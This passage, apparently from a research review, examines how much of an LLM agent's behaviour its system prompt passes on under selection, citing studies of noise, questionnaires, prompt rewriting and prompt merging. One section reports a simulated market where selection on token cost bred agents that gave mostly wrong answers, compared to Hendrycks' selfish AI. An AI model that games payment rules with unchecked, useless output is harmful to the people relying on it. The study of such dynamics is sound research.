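How heritable performance would be in a population like this depends on what varies within it. Average scores for the best and worst levels of information differed by 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, depending on the task. In a population split evenly between those two levels, repeatability would be roughly 0.35 to 0.48. For instructions to verify the answer, the difference was at most 0.13 standard deviations, and the same calculation gives a repeatability below 0.005.

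Those instructions hardly changed what the agents did, either. In a comparison that used two of the models, agents checked their answer against reference data in 19% of runs with no instruction to verify and 22% with the strictest one. If half of a population had each prompt, the heritability of this behaviour in a single run would be about 0.001. Software could therefore copy the instruction exactly for any number of generations and pass on little disposition to verify. Giving agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled the share of runs in which they checked.

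The amount of noise also depended on the configuration. On the galaxy task, every completed run with a full recipe matched the specialist's score. Without extra information, about nine in ten completed runs did no better than a trivial answer. V_E then averages over agents with very different variances, as in the constructed example, where the 10% prompt had more than four times the variance of the 2% prompt.

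Refusing harmful requests is closer to what people usually mean by a disposition. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) 876 harmful requests, repeating each request five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, received different labels across the five attempts. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. For one model at temperature 1, the label of a single response matched a verdict based on many samples only 90% of the time.

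Some of this variation comes from the labelling. Larsen traces at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model at temperature 0 to the judge, and two judges disagreed on about one response in nine. In a heritability study, the judge's mistakes would count towards V_E and make the agents look less consistent than they are.

### Which behaviour to measure

The same runs can look stable or erratic depending on which trait is measured. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all variation came from the model. To compare the order of tool use in two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence,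 and subtracted the result from 1. This similarity averaged 0.87. Similarity between the inputs to the tools, such as dates and search terms, averaged 0.69, and the wording of the final answers matched in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

Agents that used the same tools in the same order on every run were more often right, while differences in what they entered into those tools had no clear relation to success. A developer who measured the heritability of exact wording would find almost none, even if the agents reliably did the same job in different words. The tasks were short, though, and the order of actions may be less stable on longer ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them.

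Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general questions that need tools and one of simulated customer service. They define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was modest at best for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

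Agents can have high consistency and low repeatability. With p as the rate of misbehaviour, the formula gives a consistency of 0.92 for the 2% prompt in the constructed example and 0.64 for the 10% prompt. The average is 0.78, yet repeatability is 0.03. Consistency is high because nearly all the agents behave well nearly all the time, so it is a poor measure of how they differ. If every agent had the 2% prompt, consistency would rise to 0.92 and repeatability would fall to zero.

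For selection, the measurement must rank the candidates correctly. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, collected 8,000 runs of four models on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. Mehta then resampled the data to simulate single-run evaluations, which ranked the models wrongly 29.3% of the time.

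Totals over many tasks vary less from run to run. In *MemCode* (2026), an agent with a long-term memory answered 1,540 questions about long conversations six times at temperature 0, and its accuracy varied by only 0.84 percentage points. Accuracy varied most in the smallest category, which had 96 questions. An average over tasks is a good trait to measure if the developer cares about overall accuracy, but it can hide a change in a disposition that matters on only a few tasks.

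### Answers to personality questionnaires

Many researchers study the dispositions of language models by giving them personality tests written for people. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues had models rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5 in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference. The statements came from two standard tests, one for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one for darker traits such as narcissism, and from versions of both adapted to language models. The methods section lists 29 models, but the abstract gives 25. Most experiments used 250 runs, each with the questions in a different random order and the earlier answers still visible to the model.

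Larger models gave steadier answers, but even above 400 billion parameters, the answers to a question typically had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points. Since the temperature in the main experiments was 0, this variation came from the order of the questions, not from sampling. It still counts as execution noise if parent and offspring each receive the questions in their own random order.

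When Tosato and colleagues had models reason before answering, at a temperature of 0.6, the answers tended to vary more. They suggest that models find different justifications on different runs, which lead to different answers. Assigning a character in the prompt had mixed effects. Models told to answer as a Buddhist monk varied less than the ordinary assistant, while models told to answer as a person with schizophrenia varied more. Keeping earlier answers in context made models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger models more consistent.

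Heritability depends on how much the prompts differ as well as on V_E, which is 0.09 when the standard deviation is 0.3. With that V_E, repeatability is 0.10 if the averages for different prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.92 if their standard deviation is 1.

Blunt instructions can produce very large differences in questionnaire scores. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, told six models that they had a high or low level of one trait and gave them a questionnaire 100 times for each setting. GPT-4o Mini scored 4.93 out of 5 on extraversion when told it was high and 1.15 when told it was low. Claude 3 Haiku still scored 3.39 on agreeableness when told it was low. That prompt did not have its intended effect, but inheritance need not have failed, since an exact copy of the prompt would produce an equally agreeable agent.

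The same distinction applies to *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*. Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) created ten agents with detailed personality descriptions and report that advanced models express these personalities accurately. Their measures compare each agent's test answers with its description, so an agent could give the same answers every time and still match its description poorly.

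*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) comes closer to measuring repeatability. Its identifiability score is the share of agents, all started from the same prompt, whose descriptions of themselves lie close enough to a common reference. If 90 of 100 agents give a matching description, the score is 0.9. In the paper's experiments, agents' descriptions of themselves moved further from the original prompt as a conversation went on. The score does not show whether different prompts produce different agents, since it could be 1 even if every agent, whatever its prompt, described itself as a helpful assistant.

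Their persistence score, which compares an agent's account of its identity and goals from one session to the next, is harder to use because it divides each change by the largest difference between any two sessions. An agent whose account hardly changes can therefore score the same as one whose account changes completely, if the changes follow the same pattern. With only two sessions, the score is close to zero whenever the accounts differ noticeably.

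### From answers to actions

Even a steady questionnaire score may be a poor guide to what an agent does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares 25 models' agreement with statements about themselves to their responses in scenarios written to match those statements. The self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, and often did not even rank the models correctly. One reason is that general statements leave out the details of a situation. A model may agree that it tends to recommend putting the other person's view first, but sensibly advise against doing so when that view is harmful.

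*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that models give coherent personality profiles that fail to predict their choices in behavioural tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) questions whether the fault lies with the models or with the Big Five, whose broad traits are known to be limited predictors of behaviour. It also distinguishes two reasons why a model's answers and actions might agree. A stable property of the model may shape both, or the model may act in line with its answers only because they are still in its context. The difference matters for inheritance because agreement of the second kind would not carry over to a copy that starts a new session with only its parent's prompt, without the parent's answers.

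Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which self-reports did correlate with behaviour, though they acknowledge that others dispute the tests' validity and that their own results may not carry over to actions. A questionnaire could save many runs if it predicted the behaviour in question, but that needs checking for each behaviour. Reasoning, for instance, made questionnaire answers more variable, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable at tasks. These results do not strictly conflict, because Rabanser and colleagues' overall measure includes more than consistency. Different lines of reasoning may also converge when a task has a correct answer, and a questionnaire item such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" has none.

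## Prompts rewritten by a model, with and without selection

In the constructed example, every offspring received its parent's prompt word for word. In many experiments, a language model instead writes the offspring's prompt by revising the parent's. Offspring can then behave differently from their parents both because the prompt has changed and because each run is sampled. The rewriting model may also tend to change prompts in one direction, for example by adding explanations, whether or not selection favours that change. This transmission bias can shift behaviour over generations, and the shift is easy to mistake for an effect of selection.

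### Stories and donations

Text changes a good deal even when nothing selects it. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, passed a children's story down a chain of 50 agents, each of which read the previous agent's story and told its own. The stories changed in bursts, and between bursts the agents passed them on unmodified. From generation 14 to generation 41 the stories stayed similar to one another. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared after a few generations. In further simulations with groups of ten agents, the stories stayed close to those of the first generation when agents were told to repeat them. When agents were told to make minor changes or to combine two stories, the stories moved away from the first generation's and became more like each other. Perez and colleagues call these results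 preliminary.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) adds selection. Twelve agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of the agents can give some of their units to a partner, who receives twice that amount. The group gains most if everyone gives generously, but an individual does better by keeping its units. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before playing. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents write strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continues for ten generations.

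The outcome depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs. With GPT-4o, average resources fell slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then collapsed. Selection may have contributed, because in the best Claude run the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any strategy it revises more generous, donations will rise even with survivors picked at random.

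Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say that ruling it out would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. The new agents could also improve on the advice by reasoning, since they knew the rules and the aim of the game. Both effects belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, which the experiment had no condition to measure separately.

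### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a condition. Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. In each round, all agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers every time. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 1, with extended reasoning off, and differed only in their system prompts. The first 20 prompts were rewrites of a two-sentence original, which told the model that it was an assistant for an arithmetic service and should submit its answer with a tool.

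Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rewrote the prompts. Its instruction was to vary the prompt, and it could change the structure or framing and add or remove sentences and constraints. The instruction did not mention the market or the parent's results. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not work out a strategy as the agents in the donor game could.

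Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that was always wrong went bankrupt in the third round. In the token market, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token cost 1, so an agent that averaged more than 100 tokens per answer lost money. The software replaced each bankrupt agent by picking a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and having the model rewrite that parent's prompt.

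The neutral condition had no payments. The software removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and used the same sets of problems in all three.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round | Founding lineages left | Final agents from the largest lineage |
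|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

All four changes in the two markets were statistically significant (p of 0.02 or less after correction for the paper's 12 tests), but neither change in the neutral condition was. The prompts changed in ways that fit the results. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations, while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

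A founding lineage consists of one of the first 20 agents and all its descendants. The neutral condition lost about two thirds of these lineages by chance, so a loss of lineages is not in itself evidence of selection. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate but lost far more lineages. In eight of its ten runs, the entire final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Agents in the token market also remained under pressure to the end, since one that used 160 tokens still lost 60 units a round. In the accuracy market, an agent that was right 94% of the time made a profit, and an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, compared with 1.99 in the token market.

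### Transmission bias in the neutral condition

When removals and parents are chosen at random, an agent's behaviour does not affect how many copies it leaves. Apart from chance, the population's average can change only if copies differ systematically from their parents, so the neutral condition gives a direct estimate of transmission bias. In that condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and token use by 73 tokens. Because 48 new agents entered a population of 20 before the last round, an average agent in that round was 2.4 rewritings away from its founder. Each rewriting therefore added about 12 percentage points of accuracy and 30 tokens.

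These estimates are rough because they come from only ten runs. The corrected p-values were 0.117 for accuracy and 0.129 for tokens, so the bias may be zero, but it could also be large. The problems in the first and last rounds also had different numbers, so one set may have been easier. Comparing conditions within the last round avoids this, because all three had the same problems.

By that comparison, selection accounts for three of the four changes in the markets. Final accuracy was higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041) and lower in the token market (p = 0.005), and token use was lower in the token market (p = 0.002). The fourth change was a rise in token use in the accuracy market. Agents there ended at 443 tokens and neutral agents at 383, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.212). Since prompts seem to have become wordier without selection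 too, Pilgrim and colleagues cannot attribute this rise to selection.

The comparison may be too strict in this case. The accuracy market gained only 18.6 new agents per run, so its final agents were about 0.9 rewritings from their founders instead of 2.4. At 30 tokens per rewriting, bias would explain only about 28 of the 131 extra tokens. Selection for accuracy probably caused much of the rest, but this calculation relies on an uncertain estimate and assumes the bias is the same for every prompt.

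### What the copies inherited

*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* warns that a population's average can rise without any inheritance, merely because selection eliminates the weaker starting prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues do not report the slope of offspring on parent, which would settle how much the copies inherited, but their other figures show that elimination was not the main cause of the improvement.

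In the accuracy market, at most 5.1 of the final 20 agents were founders, because every surviving founder counts as a surviving lineage. The other 14.9 or more were rewritten copies, which must have averaged at least 92% accuracy for the whole population to average 94%. Only 18.6 copies had entered the market in each run. Even if the copies that did not survive had been wrong every time, all the copies together would have averaged about 74%, twice the founders' 37%. Judging by the neutral condition, rewriting a randomly chosen founder's prompt once would raise accuracy only to about 50%. The copies did better because their parents were successful, so the rewritten prompts must have passed on some of the behaviour behind that success.

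In the token market, nearly all the final agents were rewritten copies. They used about half as many tokens as the founders, although rewriting without selection tended to increase token use. Survival contributed here too, since copies that used few tokens lasted longer. Without the slope, we cannot tell how much of the change came from survival and how much from inheritance.

Some parents must have just been lucky, because in the accuracy market a new agent that answered its first problem correctly had the same profit per round as one that had been right 20 times in a row.

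Someone could estimate the slope from the published prompts and transcripts, but noise would flatten it. Agents in the neutral condition lasted about seven rounds on average. If an agent is right half the time, its score over seven problems has a standard deviation of 0.19 from execution noise alone. A better test would run each prompt from a sample of parents and their rewritten copies on a few hundred new problems.

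### Accuracy lost by charging for tokens

Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in the token market, although nothing there penalised wrong answers. It fell because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning they tend to vary together, so selection on one also changes the other. A model that writes out the steps of a long multiplication is more often right, but it uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it did not depend on selection.

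This effect requires a correlation between the prompts' average effects, and the fall in accuracy in the token market is good evidence that one exists. A correlation between agents' measured scores is not enough, because execution noise alone could produce it if agents were right more often in rounds when they happened to write more.

The correlation also does not predict the size of the effect. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose 57 points while token use rose by 131 tokens, or 0.44 points per token. In the token market, accuracy fell 27 points while token use fell by 149 tokens, or 0.18 points per token. One reason for the difference is that accuracy started at 37%, so it could fall by at most 37 points.

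Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap but useless agents of the token market to the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicted. They emphasise that no agent was pursuing its own interest, because selection acted on the composition of the population. The comparison is limited because the researchers wrote the payment rules and the software controlled all reproduction, so these agents were domesticated in Boudry's sense. The market also paid for answers that no one checked, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where customers verify the work. They tested only one model on one kind of task, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The experiment still illustrates the risk that breeders take when they select for one trait without watching others.

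### Bias that depends on the starting point

A neutral condition measures the average bias for whatever prompts are in the population, and the bias may differ for other prompts. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, devised a way to describe this. They gave six models 20 texts written by people and had each model rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it, then do the same to the result, 50 times in all. They measured four properties of the texts, such as length and toxicity, and for each property fitted the line

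final value = I + s × initial value,

where s is the slope and I the intercept. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text towards the value I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − s.

Suppose I is 2 and s is 0.6, so that the attractor is at 5. A text that starts at 10 then falls to 8, and one that starts at 2 rises to 3.2, so the same process produces opposite biases. In a population centred on 5, the average would not change, even though every text loses 40% of its distance from the attractor. Measuring only the average in a neutral condition would therefore show no bias, and the slope is needed to detect the loss of inherited differences.

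This is the regression of offspring on parents, applied to text over 50 generations instead of one. If every rewriting had the same effect, a slope of 0.5 over 50 rewritings would mean a slope of 0.986 for each. Such a small loss would be hard to detect in a single generation. Perez and colleagues measured the text itself, so the parent's value contains no execution noise. For a system prompt, one would have to measure the agent's behaviour over many runs before and after rewriting.

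Attraction was weakest when models rephrased texts, stronger when they took inspiration from them, and strongest when they continued them. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and texts soon converged on almost no toxicity. The direction of change could also depend on the model. Over the 50 steps, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B. All of these models are old, so the method will stay useful for longer than the results about particular attractors.

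The bias towards longer output in the neutral market is not general. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes the opposite in agents that accumulate notes on how to do their tasks. When a model rewrote all of an agent's notes at every step, it tended to compress large sets of notes into much shorter, less informative summaries, and performance dropped sharply. Starting length may explain part of the difference, since a long set of notes can be shortened far more than a two-sentence prompt can.

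A text that is rewritten repeatedly does not always keep drifting further from the original. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and found that drift levelled off at a limit set by noise and that reminders of the original goal reduced it. This would be expected if random changes pushed the text away from an attractor and each rewriting pulled it back.

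### Three hundred rewritings without selection

Selection also needs new variants, and a model that keeps rewriting its own output may stop producing them. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this with short programs that steer an agent around a grid. For example, a program might turn the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move it forward. At each of 300 steps, a model received the current program and an instruction to change it. The new program replaced the old one if it was valid, whether or not it steered the agent better.

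The researchers counted the different programs and skeletons each chain produced. A skeleton is a program with the details removed. The skeleton of the example is "if some condition holds, do one action, otherwise do another", so replacing "left" with "right" makes a new program but not a new skeleton.

The first experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, giving 150 chains. In 71% of them, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps, and in 87% it produced fewer than 20 skeletons. The median was about 10 skeletons. Most chains produced little that was new after 50 to 100 steps.

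For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with a classical mutation method from genetic programming, the field that evolves computer programs. This method replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated part. It produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain. It used the same starting programs and programming language as the model, so the lack of variety in the model's chains was not due to a shortage of possible programs.

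The researchers then ran 30 chains for each of four instructions, all from the same starting program:

| Instruction asked for | Different programs, average | Different skeletons, average |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A slightly restructured program | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Results for the same instruction varied little between chains, but the effect of a new wording was hard to predict. Five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each produced only 4 programs from the smallest starting program, while the request for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41. From the largest starting program, the same five instructions each produced 155 to 241 programs but no more than 7 skeletons, because the model mostly swapped details and a larger program has more of them.

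Variety also depended on the model. Among seven models and variants, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs and a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs, the most a chain of this length can contain. Reasoning increased variety in both models the researchers tested with and without it. They ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so the ranking of models is tentative.

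Many chains ended by switching back and forth between two programs. Such a chain produces no new variants, but its programs still resemble their parents closely. Differences between chains remain heritable if each chain settles into its own loop, but they disappear if all settle into the same one, leaving selection nothing to act on. Gurkan and colleagues counted how often a chain returned to its own earlier programs, which does not show whether different chains ended in the same loop. They also compared only the text of the programs, and two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently if one turns left where the other turns right.

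Ordinary language also falls into loops when models repeatedly rephrase it. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the model always chose the most likely token, the output usually settled quickly into one repeated sentence or a short cycle. One chain alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling at temperature 0.7 or switching between instructions produced many more different sentences. When models rephrased paragraphs instead, the whole paragraph seldom recurred exactly within 50 steps, but individual sentences often did.

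System prompts are closer in length to paragraphs, so exact loops are less likely in a population of prompts. The average lineage in the market experiment also went through only two or three rewritings, far fewer than most of the program chains took to level off. We don't know whether selection would have kept working over hundreds of rewritings. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection might push a model out of its usual patterns, but they did not test this. Because the wording of an instruction has unpredictable effects, they recommend first running a chain without selection to find instructions that keep producing new variants.

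## Prompts built from two parents

Every rewritten prompt in the market experiment had one parent, but developers also have models combine two prompts, hoping the child will keep the strengths of both. Unlike an animal, which gets half its genes from each parent, the child prompt may take a lot from one parent and nothing from the other. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, October 2026) measures how far such children take on the second parent's behaviour.

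### A negotiation in six messages

The agents all run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and differ only in their system prompts. The twelve starting prompts, each one or two sentences long, describe negotiating styles such as taking a hard line, trading one issue for another or conceding. Two agents have to divide a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, each of which goes entirely to one agent. They exchange six messages, each of which either proposes a division or accepts the current offer. Each agent has its own private values for the three issues, and its score is the share of its total value that it obtains. If they never agree, both score zero.

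A prompt's results in live games depend on its opponents, so Chong and colleagues describe its behaviour with eight scripted situations. Each is a single turn in a game whose earlier messages are fixed. In one, the agent values the patent at 50, the territory at 30 and staffing at 20, and it has only one message left. The opponent has refused to offer anything except staffing. Accepting gains 20 and any other move gains nothing, but a hard-line agent may still refuse.

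Each agent answers every situation 24 times at temperature 0.8. Its behaviour profile is how often it claims each of the three issues and how often it accepts. The researchers do this twice and average the results, so each profile is based on 384 replies. The remaining noise in a profile is about 6% of the typical distance between two parents, so the profile is a good estimate of the agent's disposition in these situations.

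### Four ways to merge

The child's prompt starts from the prompt of one parent, the recipient, and the child should take on the behaviour of the other, the donor. All four methods work from the donor's replies to three of the eight situations, rather than the donor's prompt, and from a requested dose, which is the fraction of the donor's behaviour that the child should inherit.

| Method | How it makes the child's prompt | What the dose sets | Child at zero dose |
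|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting | The model writes a whole new prompt | A percentage in the instruction | A paraphrase of the recipient |
| Constrained rewriting | The model rewrites, but keeps word for word any text it does not replace | A percentage in the instruction | The recipient, if the model obeys |
| Appended rules | The model turns the donor's replies into short rules, which software adds to the recipient's prompt | The number of rules | An exact copy of the recipient |
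| Pasted replies | Software adds the donor's replies themselves | The number of replies | An exact copy of the recipient |

### Placing a child between its parents

To find out how much a child took from the donor, Chong and colleagues draw a line from the recipient's profile, at 0, to the donor's, at 1, and find the point on the line closest to the child's profile. If b, d and c are the profiles of recipient, donor and child, that point is at

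s = (c − b) · (d − b) / |d − b|².

As a made-up example with only two frequencies, suppose the recipient claims the patent in 90% of its replies and accepts in 10%, while the donor claims it in 50% and accepts in 40%. Their child claims it in 73% and accepts in 29%. Compared with the recipient, the child differs by −0.17 and +0.19, and the donor by −0.40 and +0.30. Multiplying the matching differences and adding the results gives 0.068 + 0.057 = 0.125. Dividing by 0.40² + 0.30², or 0.25, gives s = 0.5, so the child has moved halfway to the donor. It is not exactly on the line between its parents, since the halfway point is 70% and 25%.

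Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the donor. When the model freely rewrote recipients' prompts without seeing any donor replies, the median child was at 0.39. When it saw the replies but was asked for a dose of zero, the median was 0.30, and the two results did not differ systematically. Chong and colleagues attribute the movement to paraphrasing. Paraphrasing may pull unusual negotiating styles towards a common one, much as repeated rewriting pulls texts towards an attractor, though they do not test this. A child that behaved exactly like the average of all the prompts would, on average, be about halfway between a recipient and a donor picked at random.

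The researchers therefore subtract the position of a child made by the same method from the same parents at zero dose. Like the neutral condition in the market, this control separates transmission bias from the effect of interest, here for a single merge. If the zero-dose child in the constructed case claims the patent in 82% of its replies and accepts in 16%, its position is 0.2. The requested dose then accounts for a movement of 0.3 rather than 0.5.

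### The admission rule

Chong and colleagues ran each method on sixteen pairs of recipient and donor, making one child per pair at each dose: 0, 0.15 and 0.30. They admitted a method if the lower 95% confidence bound on its typical movement at dose 0.30 was at least 0.15, half the dose, both initially and when they measured the same children again. They rejected a method if a statistical test showed that its movement fell short of the full dose, and otherwise called it undetermined.

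The constructed child moved by 0.30, exactly the requested dose, but it would be only one of sixteen. The bound is the 36th smallest of the 136 averages obtained by pairing the sixteen movements, including each with itself. If all sixteen children had moved by 0.30, the bound would be 0.30 and the method would pass. If eight had moved by 0.30 and the other eight had not moved, 36 of the averages would be zero, so the bound would be zero and the method would not pass.

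An easier rule, under which a method passes unless it falls detectably short, would pass weak methods in a small study. Movements vary so much from pair to pair that sixteen pairs are too few to distinguish a true movement of 0.30 from one of 0.15.

### What the children took from the donor

All movements in the table are medians over the sixteen pairs, beyond the zero-dose child:

| Method | Dose 0.15 | Dose 0.30 | Lower bounds at 0.30, both measurements | Dose 0.30, five unseen situations | Verdict |
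|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended rules | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.23 | Admitted |
| Constrained rewriting | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.29 | Admitted |
| Pasted replies | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.17, 0.11 | 0.18 | Undetermined |
| Free rewriting | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.14 | Rejected |

Free rewriting produced a third of what the instruction called for. It moved a typical child from a baseline of 0.30 to roughly 0.40, which would have looked like a success without the zero-dose control, where rewriting with no donor reached 0.39.

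Fourteen of the sixteen children with pasted replies moved towards the donor even in the five test situations that played no part in the merge. In the other three, they could have moved just by quoting, because their prompts contained the donor's own answers. The verdict was undetermined because the median over all eight situations dropped from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second measurement, although the prompts were the same. Six of the children had barely moved, and a group that large can noticeably affect a bound built from averages of pairs.

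Only constrained rewriting moved children roughly in line with the dose. A second appended rule added nothing to the first, and neither did a second pasted reply. The dose in these two methods is really a count of lines, so the pass mark is somewhat arbitrary for them. A movement of 0.33 is more than twice the smaller requested dose and about equal to the larger. A developer could not use either method to make a child take more from a better donor.

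All four methods also produced children that were 5.6 to 7.9 times as far from the line between their parents as noise would explain, so the children were not simple mixtures of the two. A child's position along the line measures how much it took from the donor, but it may also have lost some of the recipient's behaviour in ways that this position does not measure.

### Forty generations of merging

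Chong and colleagues then tested whether these differences matter under selection. They ran populations of twelve agents for 40 generations, with three runs each for appended rules, pasted replies and free rewriting, but none for constrained rewriting. In each generation, every agent played five rivals. The software then drew two recipients at random and a donor for each, favouring donors with good results. The top-ranked agent had a 39% chance of being drawn as the donor. The software added the two children and removed two existing agents. In the first removal draw, the lowest-ranked agent was twelve times as likely to be removed as the highest-ranked. The requested dose rose with the donor's lead over the recipient, up to 0.30, and was zero if the donor had no lead.

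Results against current rivals cannot show progress, because the rivals may be improving too, so the researchers also scored the agents against a fixed panel of six starting prompts. They counted a run as progress only if the population's final average against this panel beat that of the best of the twelve starting prompts, which scored 0.771 over 54 matches.

| Method | Average score, start and end | Final average in each run | Child's score minus recipient's |
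|---|---|---|---|
| Appended rules | 0.65, 0.850 | 0.838, 0.852, 0.858 | +0.028 |
| Pasted replies | 0.65, 0.835 | 0.836, 0.818, 0.852 | +0.011 |
| Free rewriting | 0.66, 0.738 | 0.757, 0.718, 0.739 | −0.001 |

All six runs with appended material beat the best starting prompt, and none of the free-rewriting runs did. This result depends slightly on scoring each starting prompt over 54 matches, pooled from all nine runs. A single run gave each prompt only six matches, and the highest starting score ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 across runs, even though every run used the same twelve prompts. If each run had to beat its own highest starting score, one of the runs with appended rules would fail.

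### Elimination without inheritance

The average under free rewriting still rose by about 0.08. This could happen even if children inherit nothing. For example, four prompts that score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have an average of 0.65. If the weakest is replaced by a child that scores 0.65 and whose behaviour is unrelated to its parents', the average rises to about 0.69, because the weakest prompt was removed and the better ones were kept. Repeating this can raise the average further, but not above 0.8 as long as children score within the range of the starting prompts.

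Chong and colleagues separate the causes in an equation for the change in the average panel score θ over one generation:

Δθ̄ = (k/N) × [E(τ(θ_d − θ_b)) + μ − (2/(N + 1)) Cov(r, θ)].

N is the number of agents, k the number replaced, and r an agent's rank, with 1 for the best. The first term, inheritance from the donor, multiplies the donor's lead over the recipient by τ, the fraction of that difference that passes to the child. τ therefore has the same role as heritability in the breeder's equation. The second term, μ, is transmission bias. The last term is elimination, which raises the average whenever agents with better ranks also score better on the panel. For example, if twelve agents score 0.55, 0.57 and so on up to 0.77, and are ranked in order of score, a removed agent is on average 0.037 below the mean. Replacing two of the twelve then raises the population's average by 0.006 in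 one generation, even with τ and μ at zero.

If a child prompt scores higher than the best starting prompt, discarding the weaker starting prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Exact blending cannot explain the result either, since a blend of two parents' scores is never higher than the better one. The result does not prove inheritance, because random variation will sometimes produce a child better than any starting prompt, and selection can keep it.

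The researchers therefore sampled twelve merges from each run and measured those children in the eight situations. Under free rewriting, the median movement towards the donor was 0.00, and 18 of 36 children moved towards the donor, as many as expected by chance. The median was 0.19 with appended rules (20 of 24 children moved towards the donor) and 0.17 with pasted replies (25 of 31). Both append methods passed the admission rule again, but only by 0.01 and 0.02. These results are the best evidence that inheritance contributed to the append methods' success. Free rewriting failed to add what made the donor better, but it does not seem to have made the recipients worse, since its children scored about as well as the recipients.

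Part of the success came with a loss of variety. Both append methods return an exact copy of the recipient when the dose is zero, and by generation 40, five to ten of the twelve agents were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under free rewriting. Copies reduce the variation between configurations that selection can act on, so the gains might not have continued much longer.

The experiment tested one small model in one game, with sixteen pairs in the first part and three runs per method in the second. The model had to infer the donor's style from three replies. Free rewriting might transmit more of that style if the model could read the donor's prompt, although appended rules worked with the same three replies.

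### Rewriting that keeps what it inherits

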